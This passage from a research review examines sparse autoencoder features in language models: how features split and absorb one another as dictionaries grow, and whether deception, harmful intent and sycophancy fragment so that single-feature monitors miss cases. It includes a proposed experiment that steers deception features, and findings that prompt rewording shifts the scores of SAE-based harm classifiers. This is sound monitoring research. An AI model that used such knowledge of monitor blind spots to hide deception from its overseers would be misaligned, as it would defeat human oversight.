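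The steering strength needs a common unit. Bajwa and Poesio define one unit as the push that moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it. For a single feature, the steered vector would be

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\bar z_{\text{false}} - \bar z_{\text{true}})\,d,$$

where $\bar z_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{true}}$ are the feature's average activations on false and true answers. If these averages are 6 and 2, then α = 1 adds 4 times the decoder direction. A feature with averages of 60 and 20 in another model would get a push of 40, and the two results could share one axis. The researchers would try several values of α in both directions, because a feature can have opposite effects at moderate and extreme strengths.

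Each model would need its own controls, including random features with similar activation gaps and a matched feature from an SAE trained with a different seed. Measuring the share of broken answers and the score on an ordinary knowledge test would show whether steering makes the larger model lie more or just perform worse. The experiment could first use SAEs with 16,384 features for every model, then larger dictionaries to see whether the effect weakens with size.

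The experiment would take moderate resources. Testing one layer would require 462,000 short answers, covering five models, four dictionary sizes, seven steering strengths, 300 prompts and 11 features (the chosen one and ten random ones). Much of the work would go into the transcripts and judging whether the answers are really deceptive.

Steering would be hardest to test in small models. A model with 270 million parameters may not be able to keep up a lie in a game, so steering could fail even if the feature is present. The steering test might therefore have to start at 4B parameters, which leaves about a sevenfold range of model size. Detection can be tested at every size, because every model can read a lie that someone else wrote, but a feature that detects other people's lies may not fire on the model's own. Power-seeking would be even harder to test than lying, because it usually unfolds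 over many steps, and the smaller models may not complete enough of them for steering to change the behaviour.

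## How features split as dictionaries grow

The proposed experiment on the Gemma 3 models would start with dictionaries of 16,384 features and then move to larger ones. Dictionary size needs separate treatment because enlarging a dictionary can make a feature disappear even when the language model is unchanged.

Anthropic researchers described this effect, called feature splitting, in 2023, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a code that writes data as strings of letters and digits. The next had three, one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes readable text. The largest had many more. The narrower features usually have decoder directions close to the original's, so they form a cluster around it.

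### San Francisco and earthquakes

In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M dictionary. The number of live features rose from about 1.0 million to 2.7 million and then 11.7 million, so San Francisco's share of them stayed roughly the same. This could be a coincidence, since it is only one city.

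Splitting complicates any search for a feature's counterpart. The San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary has eleven candidate counterparts in the 34M dictionary, none of which means quite the same thing, even though both dictionaries were trained on the same language model.

Larger dictionaries also gain features for concepts that smaller ones lack. The 4M and 34M dictionaries both have a group of earthquake features near their San Francisco features. The 1M dictionary has nothing similar there, and its closest features seem unrelated to earthquakes. This differs from feature splitting, where the smaller dictionary already has a broader feature that covers the same texts.

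### How common a concept has to be

Even the 34M dictionary is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They searched for a concept's feature by running a short prompt that named the concept, taking the five most active features on the last token, and having a person judge whether any of those features' descriptions identified the concept. A dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own through a combination of other features. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

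Frequency in the training text largely decides which concepts get a feature, and Templeton and colleagues located the threshold with 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories. For all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was close to one over the number of live features:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}.$$

The measured frequencies were slightly lower than the formula suggests, so the dictionaries did a little better than predicted. The change around the threshold is gradual, and some concepts below it have features while some above it do not.

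The table applies the rule to each dictionary. The last column assumes that a novel has 130,000 tokens.

| Dictionary | Live features | Frequency with an even chance of a feature | Mentions per 100 novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34M | 11.7 million | Once in 12 million tokens | 1 |
| 4M | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens | 5 |
| 1M | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens | 13 |
| 32,768 features (extrapolated) | At most 32,768 | Once in 33,000 tokens | 400 |

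Counting the 34M dictionary's dead features would have put its threshold at once in 34 million tokens, which is almost three times too rare. The last row, for a dictionary of 32,768 features, is an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues tested only one language model, and their smallest dictionary, the 1M, was 32 times as large. If the rule does hold at 32,768 features, a concept that appears once in a million tokens is about 30 times too rare for a dictionary of that size. Many of the comparisons between small and large models used dictionaries this size or smaller, so such a concept could easily be missing from both dictionaries even if both models represent it.

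Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple explanation for the role of frequency. They assume that every concept is either present or absent and needs exactly one feature. Each time a concept occurs, the loss is 1 if it has no feature and only the sparsity penalty λ if it has one. Adding a feature for a concept with frequency $p$ reduces the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, so a dictionary with N features has the lowest loss when it covers the N most common concepts. If the N-th most common concept has a frequency of about 1/N, as Zipf's law roughly predicts for words, the result is the rule Templeton and colleagues found.

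Features never split in this model, because a second feature for the same concept gives no benefit. Features do split in real dictionaries, so some of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

### Moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much repeats a smaller one in finer detail. They did this by moving features between dictionaries, a method they call SAE stitching. They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Features can be moved without translation between dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same model.

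Leask and colleagues add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. They call a feature novel if adding it lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, because it then carries information the smaller dictionary lacks. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covers that content and the decoder now adds it twice. They call this a reconstruction feature, and they can insert it properly only by removing the smaller dictionary's similar features.

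Testing every combination would take too much computation, so the researchers sorted features by decoder cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a feature counted as novel if its similarity to every feature of the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. In Gemma, the threshold that best predicted the effect on the error was 0.4, which suggests that a threshold should be checked before it is used on another model.

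In a comparison of GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features (43%) were novel. Adding them all to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One novel feature fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Retraining alone would not produce this many novel features. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94% of the features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

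The larger dictionary had 768 more features, so at this small size most of the added features captured new content. The share probably varies. A later paper by some of the same researchers puts the novel share at about one third when a dictionary doubles.

Some reconstruction features were close to several features of the smaller dictionary, so they had not simply split off from one of them. Leask and colleagues suspected that these were combinations, and tested this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction in the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. It decomposed the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E.

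The basic directions resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2. Given descriptions of the basic directions that make up a feature, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the features' directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features. A correct list would have to be unique and complete, and its features could not be divided further. Small dictionaries are incomplete because larger ones contain features that small ones lack, and the features in large dictionaries can often be divided further. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their tests, the best size for detecting a concept with a single feature differed between data sets.

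The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence from meta-SAEs. If a model represents related concepts in similar ways, its direction for Einstein will overlap with its directions for scientists and for Germany, but the model could still use the Einstein direction as a unit. Leask and colleagues also studied only two small language models, and all their dictionaries were far smaller than 34 million features.

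A safety-relevant feature found in one dictionary could be missing from a second because the second is too small to include it or large enough to have split it. Its absence can therefore be interpreted only by taking the second dictionary's size into account.

### Absorption

Splitting can also be partial, which is harder to notice. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops firing on a case that a more specific feature now covers. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *A is for Absorption*.

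An invented two-dimensional example shows how features can split. Suppose the model represents courtesy as (1, 0) and whatever distinguishes an apology from other courtesies as (0, 1). Then "thank you" gives the vector (1, 0), and "I am sorry" gives (1, 1) because every apology is also courteous. Two different dictionaries can each rebuild both vectors exactly. In both, a feature's activation equals its encoder score, or zero if the score is negative.

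| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "Courtesy" encoder row | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| "Courtesy" decoder direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| "Apology" encoder row | (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| "Apology" decoder direction | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "thank you" | Courtesy 1 | Courtesy 1 |
| Active on "I am sorry" | Courtesy 1, apology 1 | Apology 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the courtesy score for an apology is 1 − 1 = 0, so the courtesy feature does not activate. The apology feature now points partly in the courtesy direction and reconstructs the apology by itself, since 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) ≈ (1, 1). A monitor that relies on the courtesy feature would therefore miss every apology. The texts that activate the courtesy feature most would still be thank-you notes and greetings, so its label would look correct.

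Chanin and colleagues found a real case in a 16K-feature Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on tokens that start with S, and as a classifier it scores 0.81 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for starting with S, about a fifth of the general feature's cosine. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information.

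To check that the model uses this information, they switched off the "short" feature while the model was naming the word's first letter. This had a far larger effect than switching off any other feature. When they removed the S component from the feature's direction beforehand, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

They then measured how often this happens for all 26 letters. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on the raw activations, found the dictionary features that track the letter, and looked for tokens that the classifier got right but that activated none of those features. They counted a token as absorbed if one other feature affected the spelling much more than the rest did and pointed partly in the direction of the letter.

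Every dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones, showed absorption. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports mean rates of up to about 0.35. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several features together absorb the general one or the general feature still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already moved the spelling information to a later token.

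Spelling is a convenient test for absorption because the right answer is always known. For most concepts, including deception, researchers don't have a reliable list of the cases in which a feature should fire, so absorption would be much harder to detect.

Ordinary splitting need not be a problem. One Gemma Scope dictionary has separate features for words that start with a lowercase l and words that start with a capital L, and anyone who wants to detect the letter can combine the two. With absorption, a feature misses some of the cases it should detect, and those cases are scattered over features labelled for something else. Chanin and colleagues warn that this may make features unreliable for tracking behaviour such as deception.

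*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a dictionary may describe the model correctly even when its features differ from the expected list. Gemma might handle the first letter of "short" differently from that of other words. The reconstruction cannot show whether it does, so researchers need separate evidence about what the model represents, such as the test in which Chanin and colleagues removed the S component.

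### Why training favours specific features

In the courtesy example, the absorbing dictionary uses one active feature for an apology instead of two, and its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2. A sparsity penalty therefore favours this dictionary. TopK does too, because absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues showed that dependence between the two concepts causes absorption. They built artificial data from four features, one present 25% of the time and the others 5%. When the four occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one of the rarer features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE's general feature failed to activate whenever that rarer feature was present. With these frequencies, absorption lowers the average number of active features for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25. *Feature Superposition in Neural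 Networks* works through a similar two-feature dictionary and cautions that such a calculation doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary has absorption.

The pressure to activate fewer features also encourages features that combine unrelated concepts. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active at once. With nine features, one for each combination, only one must be active. A small dictionary has no room for all nine, so combined features appear as dictionaries grow.

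*Interpretability as Compression* (2024) measures the length of the description needed to specify the activations, rather than just activity on each token. In its toy model, adding a separate feature for "A and B together" always reduces the number of active features, but it shortens the description only if A and B occur together often enough. Training to minimise description length would therefore split fewer features than training to minimise activity alone.

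*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) suggests that a feature will survive training if switching it off doesn't change the range of values the other features can take. A courtesy feature fails this condition because apologies never occur without courtesy, so switching courtesy off restricts an apology feature to zero.

*HiPACE* (2026) works out the opposite risk, in which the specific features disappear and only the general one remains. It calls this absorption too, which makes the literature harder to follow. Suppose that k specific concepts of one family are present, and that α is the size of what each adds to the shared direction. Using only the general feature leaves an error of α²k and costs one penalty λ, whereas using all the specific ones costs kλ. The two costs are equal at

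$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With α = 0.5 and k = 3, the threshold is 0.375. The general feature gives a lower loss when the penalty is above this threshold, and the specific features do when it is below. Two dictionaries of the same size could therefore describe one concept at different levels of detail just because their sparsity settings differ.

The sparsity penalty also matters in toy networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs on small networks with 64 hidden neurons and increased the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024. With a moderate penalty, the number of features in use levelled off, but with a very weak one it grew with every increase in dictionary size. This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries split more. One explanation might be that the toy networks, which solved three separate puzzles, had few general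 concepts for specific ones to take over.

### Features on curved surfaces

Some concepts vary continuously and might not correspond to a single direction. GPT-2's activations for the days of the week, for example, form a loop. Michaud and colleagues call such concepts feature manifolds and ask whether a dictionary could waste its capacity on them.

In SAEs trained on points along a circle, the features spread around the circle as the dictionary grew from 4 to 24 features, and each covered a shorter arc. Each increase reduced the loss slightly, and the circle could take up dozens of features before the gains stopped. If a concept like this is common enough, splitting it further may reduce the loss more than adding a first feature for a rare concept.

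Their model describes this competition with two numbers. The frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept that has n features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A small β means that extra features keep helping for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

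$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large has features for only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a dictionary of 100 million features, the most common concept, which was curved, took up so many of them that only 3 million concepts had any feature.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured β at about 0.05, low enough to cause trouble. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept can vary in strength, adding features stopped helping after about two per dimension. They consider this case more realistic and see it as the strongest argument against the worry.

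Their estimate of α is weaker. They measured how quickly firing frequencies fall across Gemma Scope features, got slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and took α to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative.

They also checked whether real dictionaries contain features that point in nearly the same direction, as features sharing a small curved surface should. Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had few such features. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead. The live features next to them often fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers could not explain why. In an image model, a larger share of features had very close neighbours, though some may be duplicates.

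### Matryoshka SAEs

The main proposed remedy changes the training objective so that general features have to keep working. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once, like Russian dolls. On Gemma 2 2B, their dictionary had 65,536 features, and the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 each had to rebuild the activation vector without help from the later ones. The loss adds up the errors:

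$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m features, and a small extra term keeps features from dying.

Suppose courtesy is in the inner dictionary and apology only in the outer one. With absorption, the inner dictionary has no active features on an apology, so its error on (1, 1) is 2. If the courtesy feature fires, the inner dictionary rebuilds (1, 0) and its error is 1. The outer dictionary rebuilds the vector exactly in both cases, so absorption now increases the total error. Training keeps the courtesy feature intact as long as this increase is larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

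In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on words such as "she" and "girl" and on female names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had both specific features and a general one without such gaps.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their design on Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that sets the number of active features over a whole batch of tokens. Both dictionaries averaged 40 active features per token.

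| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka dictionaries reduced absorption by about 90%, but they explained two percentage points less variance and took about 50% longer to train. They were also better at isolating one concept without disturbing others. As they grew from 4K to 16K to 65K features, they improved or held steady on almost all measures, while the other designs often got worse.

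Bussmann and colleagues tested their own method, although they used a public benchmark. The absorption test covers only spelling, so a Matryoshka dictionary could still have gaps in features for more abstract concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes hedging, in which a dictionary too narrow for its data merges related concepts into one feature. Training to reduce reconstruction error encourages this. The small inner dictionaries might therefore avoid gaps but mix related concepts into the general features.

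*C²R* (2026) attributes feature splitting and absorption to enforcing sparsity on each token separately, and adds a term that rewards consistency across tokens. This reportedly reduces both problems without worsening reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead has the dictionary learn a hierarchy directly, so that a general feature such as punctuation can exist alongside narrower ones for commas and question marks.

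Nested dictionaries could also help researchers compare language models. If two models of different sizes each had a Matryoshka dictionary with the same inner sizes, researchers could look for a general feature among the first 2,048 features in both, where splitting should have less effect. They could search the outer features separately for narrower versions.

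## Whether concepts such as deception and harm fragment at scale

Feature splitting causes little trouble for a concept like San Francisco, because anyone can list the city's landmarks and collect the narrower features, but nobody has such a list for deception or harm. A concept has fragmented when a dictionary spreads it over so many features that no single one detects or controls it. A monitor that relies on one feature will then miss most cases.

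### Two measures and an example

To measure fragmentation, researchers need labelled texts, some that show the concept and some that don't, and a false-alarm rate F that they are willing to accept. They set a threshold $t_j$ for each feature so that it fires on a share F of the texts without the concept. One measure is then the share of real cases that the best single feature catches:

$$c_1 = \max_j \Pr(z_j > t_j \mid \text{concept}).$$

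The other is the smallest number of features that a classifier needs to reach a chosen detection rate R at the same false-alarm rate:

$$k_R = \min\{\,|S| : c(S) \ge R\,\}.$$

Here $c(S)$ is the share of cases that a classifier catches when it uses only the features in the set $S$.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activation vectors, provides a baseline for the SAE features. If the probe fails, the model may not represent the concept in a readable form. If the probe succeeds but a classifier on all the features fails, the SAE has lost the concept. The concept has fragmented only if the classifier on all the features succeeds and the best single feature fails.

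Suppose a company checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are deceptive. In one dictionary, a single feature fires on 90 of them. In another, five features (for false promises, forged documents, fake identities, hidden fees and invented statistics) fire on 18 each, with no overlap. Every feature also fires on 1% of the honest texts, and the five do so independently.

| | One broad feature | One of the five | All five together |
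|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts caught | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 | 485 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 48% | 15% | 16% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, $k_R$ for a detection rate of 90% is 1 in the first dictionary. The five features of the second dictionary together reach 90% only at a false-alarm rate of about 4.9%, so they don't meet the 1% limit. Someone who finds only the false-promises feature and mistakes it for "the deception feature" misses 82 texts. Using all five features recovers those texts but produces almost five times as many false alarms. To return to 1%, the company would have to raise the thresholds until each feature fired on about 0.2% of honest texts, and it would then miss some of the 90 detected texts.

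The effect of fragmentation on steering depends on the method. Switching a feature off changes only the tokens on which it fires, so switching off one of the five would leave 82 deceptive texts untouched. Adding a fixed vector to every token can also affect related features, because features split from a common parent often have similar directions. If two of them have a cosine of 0.7 and each encoder row equals its decoder direction, subtracting 4 units of one lowers the other's score by 2.8. Even so, strengthening one feature might make the model write false promises but not forged documents.

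A concept can also be spread so that each case activates several features at once. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, which sometimes declines to answer questions about events after its training data ends. In a 32K dictionary, the direction that separates these refusals from wrong answers breaks down into seven features, for hedging, official-sounding deference, polite phrasing, the usual opening words, "please", the first person and apology. Adding up such features can improve a detector, because they tend to fire together on the same reply. These refusals concern unknown facts and not harm. The dictionary had no feature that marked made-up answers.

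### Why value concepts might fragment

The argument that deception, harm and sycophancy will fragment at scale combines three claims: these concepts are broad, larger dictionaries tend to learn more specific features, and larger language models represent finer distinctions. A single dictionary is enough to test the first claim. Testing the second requires dictionaries of several sizes trained on one model, and testing the third requires equally large dictionaries trained on several models of different sizes.

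#### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in prompts to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They took harmful prompts from the public dataset HarmBench and harmless ones from another, Alpaca, and disguised some of them. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model past its refusals. Others became harmless through an added instruction, such as to count the words in the text. The team labeled prompts by the user's intent, not the model's reply, so a prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak succeeded.

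The training set had 4,046 prompts. To test detectors under new conditions, the researchers built a second set of 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless disguises that were absent from training. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

A linear probe at layer 20 scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 under the new conditions. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. The researchers' summary says that a good fit took about 20 features, but in their detailed results, five or more largely closed the gap. By either count, harmful intent was fragmented in these dictionaries, and the sets of features did clearly worse than the probe under the new conditions.

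Besides fragmenting concepts, the SAE discarded some of the information that made the original probe robust. When the researchers trained a probe on activation vectors rebuilt from the SAE's features, its AUROC under the new conditions was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original vectors, compared with only about 0.002 lower under the original conditions. Choosing a different set of 20 features would probably not make up for this loss.

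Training data also mattered. The original Gemma Scope SAEs were not trained on the model's own conversations. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and in some cases brought the best single feature close to the probe. Since the language model and dictionary size stayed the same, some of the apparent fragmentation must have come from the SAEs' training text. The written results show how fragmented harmful intent was, but they don't compare dictionary sizes, so they don't show whether a larger dictionary fragments it further.

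Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Its features may also capture accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts as well as they capture harm. In an early version of the experiment, only the harmless set contained questions, and one of the features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks.

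A commenter on the post suggested that the model might have its own concept that overlaps heavily with what the benchmarks call harmful intent, and that an SAE feature would follow the model's version. If this is right, some fragmentation is a mismatch between the human category and the model's, and a fairer test would be whether a feature predicts the model's behaviour, such as refusing. But the linear probe transferred almost perfectly to new sources and new disguises, so the model does seem to represent something very close to the human category in a linearly readable form.

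#### Replies to the negative result

Other tests of SAE features as detectors gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that, across many data sets, probes on SAE features sometimes beat simpler methods but had no consistent advantage. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

Defenders of SAEs have questioned whether these tests were fair. One objection, raised in a discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, is that one layer may not suit every task. A concept might need a few features at one depth and many at another, and a poor choice of layer hurts a small set of features much more than it hurts a probe on the whole vector. Fragmentation should therefore be measured at several layers, especially when comparing models of different depths. In *Rakuten SAE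 probes for PII detection*, Goodfire argues that most evaluations used clean labels and test data much like the training data, and so may have underrated SAEs. This objection fits the DeepMind experiment poorly, because the SAE features there handled a deliberate change of conditions worse than the probe did.

Changes in wording also affect which features respond. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained linear classifiers on SAE features to separate harmful from harmless prompts, using Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then added irrelevant context or formatting to the prompts, or made small edits, without changing what the user was asking for. Because the classifier is linear, the change in its score splits exactly into one part per feature:

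$$\Delta\,\text{score} = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta z_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\Delta z_j$ is the change in its activation, after scaling. A feature with a weight of 2 that changes by 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 that changes by 2 contributes 1. The features that matter most on ordinary prompts may therefore not be the ones that mislead a monitor when someone rewrites the prompt.

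Mei and Ma selected up to 20 features that shifted strongly and in a consistent direction across five rewritten versions of a prompt. On other rewritten versions, these features accounted for 43% of the total contributions in Gemma and 56% in Llama. Features selected for a different type of rewriting accounted for only 33% in Gemma and 44% in Llama. About half of the change therefore came from features outside the chosen 20, and the best 20 depended on how the prompt had changed. A feature that catches most plain harmful requests might catch far fewer after such changes. The two models have different developers and the researchers studied them at different layers, so the gap between 43% and 56% is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

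#### Evil, sycophantic and poetic personas

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, describe in more detail how a broad concept is spread across features. They trained an SAE with 32,768 features on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the average activation vector of each whole reply instead of the vector of each token. They then had the model answer questions under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged a persona, such as an evil or a sycophantic assistant. For each feature, they divided its average activation on replies that showed the persona by its average on replies that didn't. The table gives some of the ten features with the highest ratios for three personas.

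| Rank | Evil | Sycophantic | Poetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insulting speech (326) | Friendly farewells (76) | Poems and rhyming content (610) |
| 2 | Roleplay as an evil persona (269) | Praise at work (72) | Poetry and song lyrics (360) |
| 3 | Instructions for killing or harming (228) | Pep talks (65) | Archaic or flowery style (350) |
| 6 | Jailbroken personas giving harmful content (118) | Compliments and flattery (50) | Poems written for users (254) |
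| 10 | Racial discrimination and social justice (60) | Balanced general-knowledge answers (35) | Poetry and literary writing (154) |

The evil persona's features cover different activities, from insults to instructions for violence. For sycophancy, the feature that someone would find by searching for "flattery" ranks only sixth, and a feature for agreeing with the user's statements ranks ninth. The poetic persona is spread just as widely across features, but nearly all of them describe verse or ornate writing. Value-laden concepts are therefore not the only ones with many related features, though they may be the only ones whose features describe such different things.

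These lists have weaknesses as evidence of fragmentation. A feature that fires on 5% of evil replies and almost never otherwise gets a very high ratio, so the ranking doesn't give $c_1$ or $k_R$. Each list also has ten features even if one would have been enough. The feature for jailbroken personas appears in the lists for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, perhaps because all three experiments used system prompts that told the model to misbehave. Der and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no clear connection to the persona.

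Their comparison of a turn-averaged SAE with a per-token SAE suggests that the unit of text an SAE is trained on affects whether a concept fragments. When a reply wrongly claimed that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, the turn-averaged SAE's most active features included two for incorrect answers. The per-token SAE's most active features covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. In a conversation where the model gradually gave in to a user's pressure, the turn-averaged SAE had a feature for jailbreak prompts, and the researchers found no counterpart in the per-token SAE. They picked these examples by hand. But if lying is a property of a whole reply, an SAE trained on single tokens could split it into small cues even when the model represents it as one thing.

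The experiment used one language model and one dictionary size, so it supports the claim that these concepts are broad but does not show that they fragment more with scale.

### Larger dictionaries

Splitting and absorption give good reason to expect larger dictionaries to fragment broad concepts. Two studies have measured a related quantity, sensitivity, which is how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested 2,500 features in each of many Gemma Scope dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65K features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1M. Features in larger dictionaries fire less often, but the decline remained after the researchers accounted for this.

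This decline is real but small compared with the effect splitting can have. If five features should each detect a different 20 of 100 deceptive texts, together they catch 93 at a sensitivity of 0.93 and 86 at 0.86, but one feature alone catches fewer than 20 in either case. Even a narrow feature can have perfect sensitivity, because sensitivity measures the gaps in what a feature covers, not its breadth. The study also averages over all kinds of features, so it doesn't show how sensitivity changes for features for harm or deception.

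*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) compares rare and common features in TopK dictionaries trained on GPT-2. As the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 features, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. The drop for rare features grew with training, from 0.009 after 200,000 tokens to 0.031 after a million and 0.065 after ten million. A feature for a model's own strategic lies would probably be rare, so the drop for rare features is the more worrying result for safety.

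This result is also harder to attribute to dictionary size, because the number of active features per token grew at the same time. In Gemma Scope, dictionaries with more active features had higher sensitivity, so the two studies' results may differ because they used different types of SAE. Ten million tokens is also very little training data compared with the billions used for public SAEs.

The toy networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* and the Matryoshka SAEs showed that larger dictionaries need not keep dividing a concept indefinitely. So the claim that larger dictionaries favour specific features holds for common designs, and the evidence for it is strongest for spelling, place names and averages over all features. A direct test would measure $c_1$ for harmful intent across Gemma Scope's seven dictionary sizes for Gemma 2 9B.

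### Larger language models

Some evidence suggests that larger models represent finer distinctions. They need more features to reach the same reconstruction error, and Hollowell found that emotions spread over more directions in larger Gemma models. Neither result shows that a concept such as sycophancy no longer has a single best feature in larger models.

The most relevant comparison is evidence against fragmentation in larger models. In the Qwen3.5 study by Wang and colleagues, the coverage of the chosen sycophancy feature rose from 47.7% in the 2B model to 78.0% in the 35B model, with dictionaries of the same size. If larger models fragmented sycophancy, coverage should have fallen. By this measure, sycophancy showed up in other features more often in the 2B model.

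Coverage isn't quite $c_1$, though, because it ignores false alarms and requires only that the feature be among the 50 that rose most between the two answers in a pair. A feature could pass this test in every pair and still fire on thousands of ordinary polite replies. Choosing one feature per model also shows how good the best one is, but not how many others contribute.

The equal dictionary sizes may have helped keep the concept in one feature. A dictionary of fixed size describes a larger model more coarsely, so the 35B model's dictionary may have had one broad sycophancy feature where a larger dictionary would have had several narrow ones. Qwen-Scope also has a 128K dictionary for the 35B model, so researchers could check whether coverage falls with the larger dictionary, although it also has twice as many active features per token.

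*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) studied sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and 9B with probes on raw activations and on SAE features. The raw probes spread their weight over thousands of small contributions. The SAE probes put large weights on a handful of features and almost none on the rest, but were less accurate. Similarly, a small set of features captured most of the concept of harmful intent, but the raw activations contained more of it. The number of large weights is therefore a poor measure of fragmentation by itself. A probe may use only a handful of features because the concept is concentrated in them, or because the SAE dictionary does not capture the rest of it.

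Neither of these studies tested deception, and the deception experiments on several Llama and Gemma models don't measure $c_1$ or $k_R$ at matched dictionary sizes. Of the three claims, the one about breadth currently has the most support. Evidence from other concepts supports an effect of dictionary size, and the little evidence on model size suggests that sycophancy becomes more concentrated in one feature as models grow.

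### Groups of features as the unit

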